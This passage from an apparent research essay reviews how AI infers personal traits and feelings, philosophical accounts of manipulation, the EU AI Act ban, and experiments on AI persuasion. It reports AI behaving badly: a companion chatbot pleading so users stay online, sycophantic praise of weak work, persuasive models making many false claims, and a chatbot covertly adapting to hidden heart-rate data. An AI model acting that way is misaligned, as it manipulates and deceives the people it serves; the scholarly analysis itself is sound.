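Personal facts are an easier target than feelings because a person's age and home town don't depend on what an observer thinks. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested how much language models could infer about people, using comments from 520 Reddit profiles. Human labellers, who could use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from, recorded what they could establish about eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status.

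The researchers then gave the comments to language models and prompted them to reason like an investigator and offer ranked guesses. GPT-4's first guess matched the label about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did so about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that the model did the work at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times as fast. The clues could be as slight as one writer's complaint about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that points to Melbourne.

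These labels also came from outsiders, and the score covers only attributes that the labellers could work out with some confidence, so GPT-4 could not necessarily identify the income of 85% of Reddit users. But a labeller who establishes someone's city from several independent comments has much firmer evidence than one who guesses at a mood. GPT-4 is several generations old, and its successors are probably better at this kind of reasoning.

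Personality is harder for machines to read. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024), Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate five standard personality traits from people's Facebook updates, then compared the estimates with the users' own questionnaire answers. The average correlation was .29, similar to that of purpose-built personality software and almost the same as the link between expressions and emotions. Estimates this weak are of little use for judging one user, but they could still help someone sort millions of users into rough groups.

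Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found a mismatch between the political stances outsiders inferred from people's social media posts and the same people's answers in opinion surveys. People may express views in public that they don't hold in private, and a model that analyzes only their public posts will classify those views as their real ones.

### Meaning within a group

To interpret shared meaning, a system takes words or symbols with some context and is prompted to explain what they mean to the people concerned. Only those people are suitable judges of its answer. They may disagree with each other for good reasons, which helps explain why there are fewer accuracy figures for this task than for the others.

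A complete outside description of a practice can still miss its meaning. Kommers and colleagues give the example of the Kula Ring, in which Trobriand Islanders, who live off Papua New Guinea, crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The objects symbolized achievement and standing, but a record of every transaction would make the trade look pointless. Kommers and colleagues also distinguish a symbol's cultural meaning from its meaning in one person's life. Knowing someone's background makes the personal meaning easier to guess, but people can reject the meanings they grew up with.

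Groups with a shared history create the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) draws on two studies of how experienced Wikipedia editors make sense of long discussions. The editors used the arguments, cited rules and participants' names on the page. They also relied on knowledge from outside it, such as how the community applies a rule in practice and each participant's experience, role and relationships. In a company, everyone in a meeting may know that one argument comes from an important stakeholder the group usually defers to. A newcomer who read a summary listing the arguments would not learn this.

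Cho and colleagues warn that an AI summary may then favour whoever writes in a form the system processes easily, or report a consensus that doesn't exist. Their paper proposes a model of the process and does not measure how often such errors happen. Much of the missing knowledge is also written down. Wikipedia keeps editors' histories and past disputes, and an employer may hold years of internal messages. A system's omissions in these groups may depend more on which records its operator lets it read than on its ability to interpret.

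Coded political language tests the same ability, because a dog whistle works only if outsiders miss it. Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of more than 300 dog whistles for *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023). GPT-3 could identify some of them, but its performance varied widely by type of term and target group. They also found that a widely used toxicity detector rated hateful sentences as less toxic when a dog whistle replaced an open reference to the group.

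Most of that work concerns American politics. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, warn that moderation systems may miss offensive terms specific to other cultures and so allow violent speech to spread there. Models have improved greatly since then, but a term a small community coined last month will appear in little or no training data.

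### Which tasks machines do well, and for whom

Machines do best at inferring personal facts from text, where a 2023 model already came close to human investigators at a fraction of the cost. They are also good at predicting what people in a described situation are likely to feel. They classify common expressions such as happiness fairly well but rarer ones badly. Their inferences about one person's actual feelings from a face or voice remain unreliable, and their grasp of shared meaning is the hardest ability to assess. The claim that AI can interpret many people at low cost is therefore strongest for written text, which companies and governments can also collect easily.

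Performance depends on whose expressions are being read. In a study that Barrett and colleagues describe, members of the Fore, a remote society in Papua New Guinea, showed how their faces would look in short emotional stories. American students who labelled these expressions from a list of six emotions recognised happiness 73% of the time and fear 18%. Trobriand Islanders and Māori have interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers call fear as a threat or as anger. The differences are smaller among more industrialised societies. The study of reactions to 2,185 videos found that facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, but that many expressions were subtler in Japan than in North America and Europe. A system calibrated to Western intensity could mistake a strong reaction in Japan for a mild one.

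Telling a model about a person's background does not easily correct for this. When Li and colleagues gave language models each author's age, gender and race, the improvement was statistically detectable but too small to matter much in practice. Human annotators gained more from belonging to the author's group.

Evidence on age is more limited. Peters and Matz found that the models' personality estimates were more accurate for younger people and women on several traits. Li and colleagues had too few participants in each group to separate the effect of age from those of gender and race.

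A disability can stop a person's face from showing what they feel. Dawel and colleagues describe people with emotional facial paresis, caused by neurological damage, who can smile on request but do not smile spontaneously when something pleases them. People with volitional paresis smile spontaneously but cannot do so on request. Dawel and colleagues also cite research that finds differences in the facial expressions of autistic people. An interviewer who knows that a candidate has a condition that prevents spontaneous smiling can ask her how she feels, but software that scores her smiles would record her as indifferent even if she badly wants the job.

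## When persuasion becomes manipulation

A counsellor who has read the widow's messages might use them to persuade her to see a doctor, while a lender might use them to sell her a loan she can't afford. Whether either manipulates her depends on how they influence her.

Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, while rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine. Coercion removes a person's options but can leave their reasoning intact, as when a robbery victim decides to hand over her purse. Deception causes someone to hold a false belief, and many theorists treat it as one form of manipulation.

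A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label gives shoppers something to think about, whereas a cafeteria that puts salad at eye level relies on diners not noticing. Defenders of nudging reply that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers that a man on a crowded train is bound to bump into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival job candidate out of the door on purpose.

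Very little influence bypasses reasoning altogether. Subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine, but its power is almost certainly overstated. People subjected to guilt trips, nagging or exaggeration still deliberate, so the main dispute is about what counts as impairing someone's reasoning.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Vulnerabilities include both biases that most people share, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, and an individual's particular fears or debts.

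This account fits data-driven advertising well. In 2017 an Australian newspaper described internal Facebook documents about the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements but, as Susser and colleagues point out, did not deny having it. A teenager who saw an advertisement for diet pills on a bad evening could not easily learn why it appeared then.

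Some tactics seem manipulative even though they are obvious. *(Online) Manipulation* (Klenk, 2022) borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) makes a similar point about the "Daisy" advert from the 1964 US presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. People often cite it as a classic case of manipulation, though its appeal to fear was obvious.

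Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at covert influence. But Mike's attempt succeeds, because Janice stays at home. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target sees through it. Victims would then seem responsible for preventing it, and governments might educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. This objection is weaker, because an attempt to manipulate someone can be wrong even if it fails, as attempted fraud is.

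Klenk argues instead that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because many manipulators plan carefully. The account is most convincing for software that companies design to hold people's attention. For example, a meditation app's reminder is manipulative if the designers would have sent it to keep people using the app even if it gave them no reason to meditate.

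One problem is that the definition covers a lot of innocent behaviour. A job candidate who wears a suit to make a good impression may not care whether it tells the interviewer anything relevant. Klenk accepts that much selling and parenting counts as manipulation, since he uses the word without implying that anything is wrong. His position is consistent, but identifying misuse then requires a further test. Another problem arises if a campaign's software tries thousands of messages and keeps whichever work best. If those turn out to be accurate, relevant facts, voters have received good reasons even though the campaign was indifferent to whether they did.

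In 1996, Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and he defined manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A manipulator can also keep someone's attention on something that barely matters to the decision. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

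A teenager who nags for a new phone can pressure a parent without causing a false belief or unsuitable emotion. To cover such cases, Noggle broadened his account in 2025, defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. On this view, pressure gets people to act against their better judgement, as when a parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. But pressure probably does not always work this way, since a tired parent might sensibly decide that a quiet evening is worth the money.

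The example of Janice raises a different problem, because Mike sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty. If faulty emotions are judged by the influencer's own standards, as in Noggle's 1996 version, Mike isn't manipulating her. If they are judged by an objective standard, someone has to establish how guilty she should feel. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, criticises Noggle on the question of whose standard counts. This question would be especially hard to settle for an AI system that talks to people from many cultures, whose ideas about proper grief or family duty differ.

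Philosophers have not settled on any of these accounts. De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation* (2026), introduce a journal debate between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, who thinks no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define the concept. Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature people object to matters more than agreeing on a definition.

### Process harm, outcome harm and a list of mechanisms

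*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a team largely from Google DeepMind, distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the way someone influences a person, such as damage to her ability to decide for herself. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds.

Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. For example, someone might use good arguments to persuade a babysitter to serve a nutritious meal, without knowing the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation can do the reverse. A friend who uses a guilt trip to stop a woman going back to an abusive partner may leave her much better off, but it would have been better to find another way.

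El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories might help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They list six mechanisms through which a language model can persuade, and rank them by risk of process harm:

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Higher |
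| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, social pressure, gaslighting, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Using a human name, simulating emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to someone's views, personality or mood | Lower |

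An example of social pressure is a model warning a user that her friends would disapprove of her choice. El-Sayed and colleagues do not list false urgency, such as a made-up deadline, separately in their overview, but they offer the list only as a starting point.

Personalisation, the mechanism closest to interpretation, ranks lowest. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that fitting a sound argument to its audience does little harm on its own but can make the other mechanisms more effective. Fearmongering, for instance, may work better on someone the system has identified as anxious. If they are right, better interpretation is dangerous mainly when combined with other mechanisms, and a rule against tailoring messages would restrict many harmless ones.

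The case for focusing on process harm has weaknesses. El-Sayed and colleagues say there is widespread consensus that the process of manipulation is harmful, but Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because people use mild forms to ease awkwardness and get along. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) argues that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. Persuasion and manipulation are also hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite real health benefits and shame a client about her body in the same conversation.

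### Four hard cases

Suppose a health service uses AI to work out why some Muslim patients are avoiding a vaccine, then tells them, truthfully, that the vaccine contains no pork gelatine. The patients can check this, and the service isn't exploiting a weakness or leading them into a mistake. Under Klenk's account, the message would be manipulative only if the service didn't care whether it answered the patients' worry and would have sent any message that raised the vaccination rate.

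The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter standard for democratic persuasion, which rules out appeals to reasons the persuader does not accept. A secular official would fail it by telling believers that their scripture requires them to protect life. The standard seems too strict if the official is open about not sharing the faith, but reasonable if he pretends to share it. The patients might also object that the service inferred their religion without asking, although that complaint is about monitoring.

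In the second case, an online shop infers from a woman's posts that she is feeling low and shows her a truthful advert for a coat that evening. Susser and colleagues' account clearly covers this, because the shop hides its reason for the timing and exploits her mood. It would still be an attempt at manipulation if the software had misread her and she was only tired. Noggle's account is less decisive. If her low mood makes the coat seem more important than it is, she has made a mistake, but if she has needed a coat for weeks and this one is cheap, she may not have.

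A shop might advertise a coat to a woman on an evening when her mood is low. Her mood gives her no reason to buy a coat, though it does give her a reason to call a helpline. Few people would object if a helpline advertised to her that same evening, so timing alone can't be the problem.

In the third case, a user tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely without her. The plea is open, so it counts as hidden influence only if she doesn't realise that the company wants her to stay. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that expressions of emotional dependence risk deceiving people because AI systems have no emotions. If so, a user's guilt about leaving is misplaced, which fits Noggle's account. On Klenk's account, the line is manipulative if the company keeps it only because it lengthens conversations, regardless of what the system feels.

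Finally, an AI tutor might soften its criticism when a student seems upset. If it changes only its tone, she may understand her essay's faults better than if it had been blunt. The influence is hidden in one sense, because she may not notice the change, but the tutor is taking her distress into account rather than exploiting it. If it tells her that a weak essay is good, however, she leaves with a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right, among the ways models build rapport. A good test is whether the student could still list the main faults of her essay afterwards.

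### Whether disclosure is enough

If manipulation has to be hidden, disclosing an influence should stop it from being manipulation. Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. This is plausible for the coat advert. If it were labelled "shown because you seem sad tonight", the woman could decide to wait until morning. A general statement in a privacy policy would help her much less, because she still wouldn't know which advert to distrust.

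Klenk gives an example in which even full knowledge doesn't protect the target. Zaire, an expert in targeted marketing, starts to see adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The example is invented, so it can't show how often this happens, but it is plausible. Disclosure also does little against pressure. Labelling the chatbot's plea "this message is designed to keep you talking" might make some users leave, but a lonely one may stay.

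An appeal can sometimes work even when the people it addresses see through it. Klenk describes a case from the Second World War in which Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. The Black soldiers knew this was a trick, but the propagandists hoped that white soldiers wouldn't realise that they knew and would stop trusting their Black comrades. The American side eventually withdrew the Black units. A label on one person's screen cannot defeat a message like this, because each group has to know what the other knows.

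### Systems without intentions

Susser and colleagues say manipulation must be intentional, which is a problem if nobody decided that the chatbot should plead. Software that tries out different replies and keeps those that prolong conversations could learn to plead by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses. Theorists could drop the requirement of intention, keep it and deny that such software manipulates anyone, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. They could also hold designers responsible for failing to take enough care.

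El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs without reference to intention. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. This definition suits testers because they can examine a model's outputs but not any intentions behind them.

Klenk suggests that machines may be unable to avoid manipulation, since most cannot understand what it is for something to be a reason. That argument is weaker now that language models can give relevant reasons and respond to objections. But this ability doesn't show that a model chose its words in order to give reasons, and a company can still train it to prefer whatever keeps people talking.

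In judging misuse, the company's response to its chatbot's behaviour matters more than any intent in the software. If the company discovers that the chatbot pleads with users and removes the behaviour, the pleading was an accident, but keeping it because usage has risen is a deliberate choice.

### The European ban

The EU AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if a technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

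Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has no separate test of informed decision-making, but it also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) keep both requirements. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the guidelines as non-binding.

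Unlike the philosophical accounts, the law therefore depends on outcomes. A company can't escape the ban by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The wording of Article 5(1)(a) is less clear on whether "purposefully" manipulative techniques include ones that a system learned by itself.

A high threshold is sensible for an outright ban, because a law against everything Klenk calls manipulation would prohibit much ordinary advertising. But Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. If a chatbot's pleading kept a million users online ten minutes longer each night, they would together lose about 19 years every night, although no single user would suffer significant harm. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a group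 of persons, so a regulator could try to argue that these losses count together.

The law would rightly allow the truthful vaccine message. It probably wouldn't cover the coat advert, because buying an unnecessary coat isn't significant harm and a low mood isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities. Article 5(1)(b) would be much more likely to cover a ruinous loan aimed at someone in severe poverty. The widow's case is less certain, because the article lists economic situation but not bereavement.

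The companion chatbot would usually fall outside the prohibition too, unless its pleading led to harm much worse than lost sleep. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. Even in a case this serious, a regulator would still have to show that a prohibited technique or the exploitation of a listed vulnerability had helped to cause the harm.

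These two provisions would be hardest to apply to the tutor. A student who receives undeserved praise all year may fail her exams, but it would be difficult to prove that the praise was the reason. The EU's separate rule on emotion recognition might still apply to how the tutor detects distress.

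## Whether reading a person makes an AI more persuasive

The second premise of the argument about misuse is that whoever can interpret people can influence them better. To test it, researchers have to compare a tailored message with an equally good generic one. Several of the best-known experiments make other comparisons, such as AI with a human, or a message that suits its reader with one that doesn't. This accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between their results.

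### Persuasion without personal data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments of this kind, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position. In a follow-up with some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

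The researchers also randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.34 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.60. Two strategies that depend heavily on understanding the other person did worse than the simple instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences before arguing. This counts against the second premise, although it may only show that the models of the time carried out these strategies badly.

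Factual claims seem to explain much of the persuasion. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But many of the claims were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Being false probably didn't make the claims more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to invent information made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Still, few people can check more than 20 claims in nine minutes, so a chatbot that overwhelms someone with claims may impair her reasoning even if it has learned nothing about her.

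Further training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This method, which a group with little money could also use, raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

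Experiments on elections have found smaller effects, as one might expect when people already have a favourite. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The US experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI. That shift was roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. However, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far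 the results apply to real campaigns.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (an average of 0.02 standard deviations). Results varied a great deal between studies, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, so newer ones may do better. Only one of the twelve comparisons involved personalised messages, so the meta-analysis can't show whether tailoring helps.

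### What personal information adds

The evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive comes largely from two studies. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had versions of ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals tailored to particular personalities or moral values. They tested 33 effects across seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total. Of these effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

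Most of these experiments tested whether, for example, extraverts preferred an iPhone advert written for extraverts to one written for introverts. Only the last compared personalised adverts with generic ones. Matz and colleagues already knew the personalities of its 297 participants, and asked ChatGPT to write an advert to suit each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike trainers, the gain in ratings was 0.17 points, which could have been due to chance. Participants didn't have to buy anything, and the effects on how much they said they would pay were generally weaker than the effects on how persuasive they found a message.

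In one of the earlier experiments, some participants learned that an AI had written the adverts, and others also learned that it had aimed them at different personalities. Neither disclosure detectably reduced the appeal of adverts that matched a participant's personality.

In the second study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person online for ten minutes. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

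When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, their odds of coming to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without that information. This figure combines the effect of personalisation with any advantage GPT-4 already had over a human, though newspapers and later papers often cite it as the effect of personalisation alone. Without personal information, GPT-4's estimated advantage was 21.9%, which could have been due to chance. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812 by 1.219) suggests that the information raised the odds by about 49%. That difference only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people.

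Human debaters were no more persuasive when given the same information, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read and use it. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between GPT-4's tailored and untailored arguments. They suspect that GPT-4 raised different points when tailoring its arguments, which would be a simple form of interpretation, but they did not test this.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller gain. They tried personalising replies by giving models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, by training models on conversations labelled with people's opinions and nine other details, and by using the same information to choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. The effect is probably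 real, but it is less than a fifth of the gain from instructing models to use facts.

The election experiments show how easily a study can give the wrong impression about personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) explains that in three of Lin and colleagues' experiments, every participant received answers tailored to the political preferences they had given. When the researchers looked back at which strategies were associated with the largest changes, personalisation ranked first. They then ran a fourth experiment with a control group that received untailored answers, and found no significant difference between the groups.

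Other researchers have also found no clear benefit. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. Those who read arguments GPT-4 had tailored to their profiles changed their views no more than those who read a neutral text. Nobody read an untailored GPT-4 argument, so the study can't show what the tailoring added, but it was evidently not enough to make the texts persuasive.

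Yazan and colleagues found that personalisation could make an AI less persuasive. Their 407 participants read about an invented city, Harborview, whose experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. One version said it would explain the arguments in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and added suitable analogies. It was less persuasive than the plain version, as was a version that added praise and emojis. A version that combined the two was about as persuasive as the plain one. In every group, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

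This is good evidence that an AI doesn't need personal information to turn people against expert advice. It is weaker evidence against the effectiveness of tailoring in general, since few manipulators would tell someone that they were using their hobbies to persuade them.

### When the AI gets the person wrong

A system that interprets people will sometimes misread them, and the effect of those errors influences whether a manipulator gains from using it. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested this effect in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*. Each participant received a ten-cent bonus and could keep it or share it among six cancer charities after reading a social media post for each one. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to the wrong traits, so that a young, left-wing, non-religious woman might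 read an appeal written for an older, right-wing, religious man. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest.

In the first experiment, with 658 participants, posts written for the wrong kind of person brought in less money than generic posts, and correctly tailored posts did no better than generic ones. In the second experiment, with 642 participants, however, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for those aimed at the wrong kind of person. Neither pattern is secure, because the sums and effects were so small.

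People's ratings of the posts were more consistent. In both experiments, people rated GPT-4.5's posts as less persuasive than generic ones when they were aimed at the wrong person, and no more persuasive when they were aimed at the right person. In the second experiment, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.55 for posts aimed at the wrong person, 4.94 for generic posts and 4.93 for posts aimed at the right person.

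These ratings suggest that a manipulator who can't read people accurately may do better with a generic message. That would make accuracy more valuable, as the second premise requires, but only until the system stops making embarrassing mistakes. The penalty also depends on the reader noticing the mistake. A woman who receives an appeal written for a religious man will probably notice, but a calm woman who receives an advert written for anxious people may just find it dull.

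### Why the results conflict

The table shows only comparisons between tailored and untailored messages from AI, except that the donation figures also include posts written by people.

| Study | Participants | Information used for tailoring | Effect compared with an untailored message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, trip to Rome | 297 | One personality trait | 0.43 points higher out of 7 |
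| Matz and colleagues, trainers | 297 | One personality trait | No significant gain |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900, including debates between people | Six demographic facts | About 49% higher odds of greater agreement |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 across all conditions | Opinions and reasons, in some cases with nine other details | 0.43 points higher out of 100 |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Work, studies or hobbies | Less persuasive in a neutral tone |
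| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | 658 | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | No significant gain in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | 642 | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | 13.7% of the bonus instead of 11.1% |

The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. In the donation study, GPT-4.5's correctly personalised posts were rated 0.38 points more persuasive than its wrongly personalised ones, but no more persuasive than a generic post. A researcher who left out the generic post would have credited personalisation with a 0.38-point gain. Most of Matz and colleagues' experiments compared only matching and mismatched messages, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the effect came from mismatched messages putting people off.

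An experiment with a few hundred people can't reliably detect a gain of half a point out of 100. If the true gain is that small, most experiments of this size will miss it, and those that detect it will overestimate it. The confidence interval for Salvi and colleagues' estimate of 81.2% ran from 26% to 160.7%, so even their main result is compatible with a fairly modest effect.

The studies also measured different things. People can find an advert more appealing without buying the product, and a holiday gives a writer more to adapt than a pair of shoes does. Salvi and colleagues found a clear effect on topics where people had weak or moderate opinions, but not where opinions were strong. Tailoring may therefore help to sell a holiday but do little to change strong opinions on a subject such as immigration.

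Defenders of personalisation object that the experiments used the wrong information. According to Yazan and colleagues, Sandra Matz and Jacob Teeny argue that tailoring a message to people's demographic traits shouldn't work if they don't care much about those traits, and that personality or moral values would be more useful. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, largely accept this. Their earlier experiment had found no benefit from demographic tailoring, but they regard the result as a lower bound on what AI could do. The objection is less convincing against the larger study of 2025, in which the models received people's own explanations of their views. But a short explanation reveals much less than a chatbot company could learn from a year of someone's conversations, and none of these experiments gave a model anything comparable.

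Experiments that use conversations have a further problem, because a chatbot without a profile can still respond to what the person tells it. The "untailored" group therefore receives a good deal of tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from interpretation, as the model identifies which objection matters to the person and answers it. It may also come from the greater number of facts that fit into a nine-minute conversation. Nobody has separated these two effects, and doing so would test the second premise better than another comparison of profiles. Researchers could try giving some participants the replies that the model had written for somebody else with the same opinion.

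The evidence so far suggests that knowing facts about a person probably makes an AI slightly more persuasive on average, and sometimes considerably more so. It doesn't support the claim that each improvement in an AI's reading of a person brings a worthwhile gain in influence.

### One point across a million conversations

Small effects can matter to someone who can reach many people. Suppose a campaign discusses a policy with a million people, and personalisation moves each of them one point further on a 100-point scale. The number who change sides depends on where they start. If opinions are spread evenly across the scale, 1% of people are within a point of the middle on the opposing side, so 10,000 would cross it. If opinion is polarised and only 0.3% are that close, 3,000 would cross.

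Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.43 points. If opinions are evenly spread, this means about 4,300 people would change sides, or between 2,200 and 6,400 given the confidence interval. If this gain fades at the same rate as the rest of the effect, 1,500 to 1,800 of the 4,300 would still be on the other side a month later. By the same reasoning, the instruction to use facts would win over about 23,000 people at first, and the whole effect of an average conversation would win over about 94,000. A campaign with a limited budget would therefore gain more from starting more conversations than from collecting more data about the people in them.

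Several of these assumptions favour the campaign. A million nine-minute conversations would take 150,000 hours of people's time, and the participants in the experiments were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot. A rival campaign could also use the same methods, and people who change their opinion on a policy may not change their vote. Even so, a few thousand people would be enough to decide some elections.

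An average also doesn't show how the effect varies between people. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moves by that amount, or that a tenth of people move 4.3 points and the rest don't move at all. The difference matters more to a lender or a fraudster than to a political campaign, because lenders and fraudsters need only the few people on whom tailoring works best.

### Hidden heart-rate and pupil data

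Facts about a person change slowly, but feelings can change within a conversation. A system that tracked feelings could in principle press an argument when someone wavered and soften it when they became annoyed. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this with 24 people, who each wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against opinions the participants had chosen from a list.

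The headset could measure heart rate and pupil size. In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received figures for how much these had varied since its last message, along with the participant's resting levels. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, it received neither the figures nor the instructions. The experimenter didn't tell participants about the sensing until halfway through the session.

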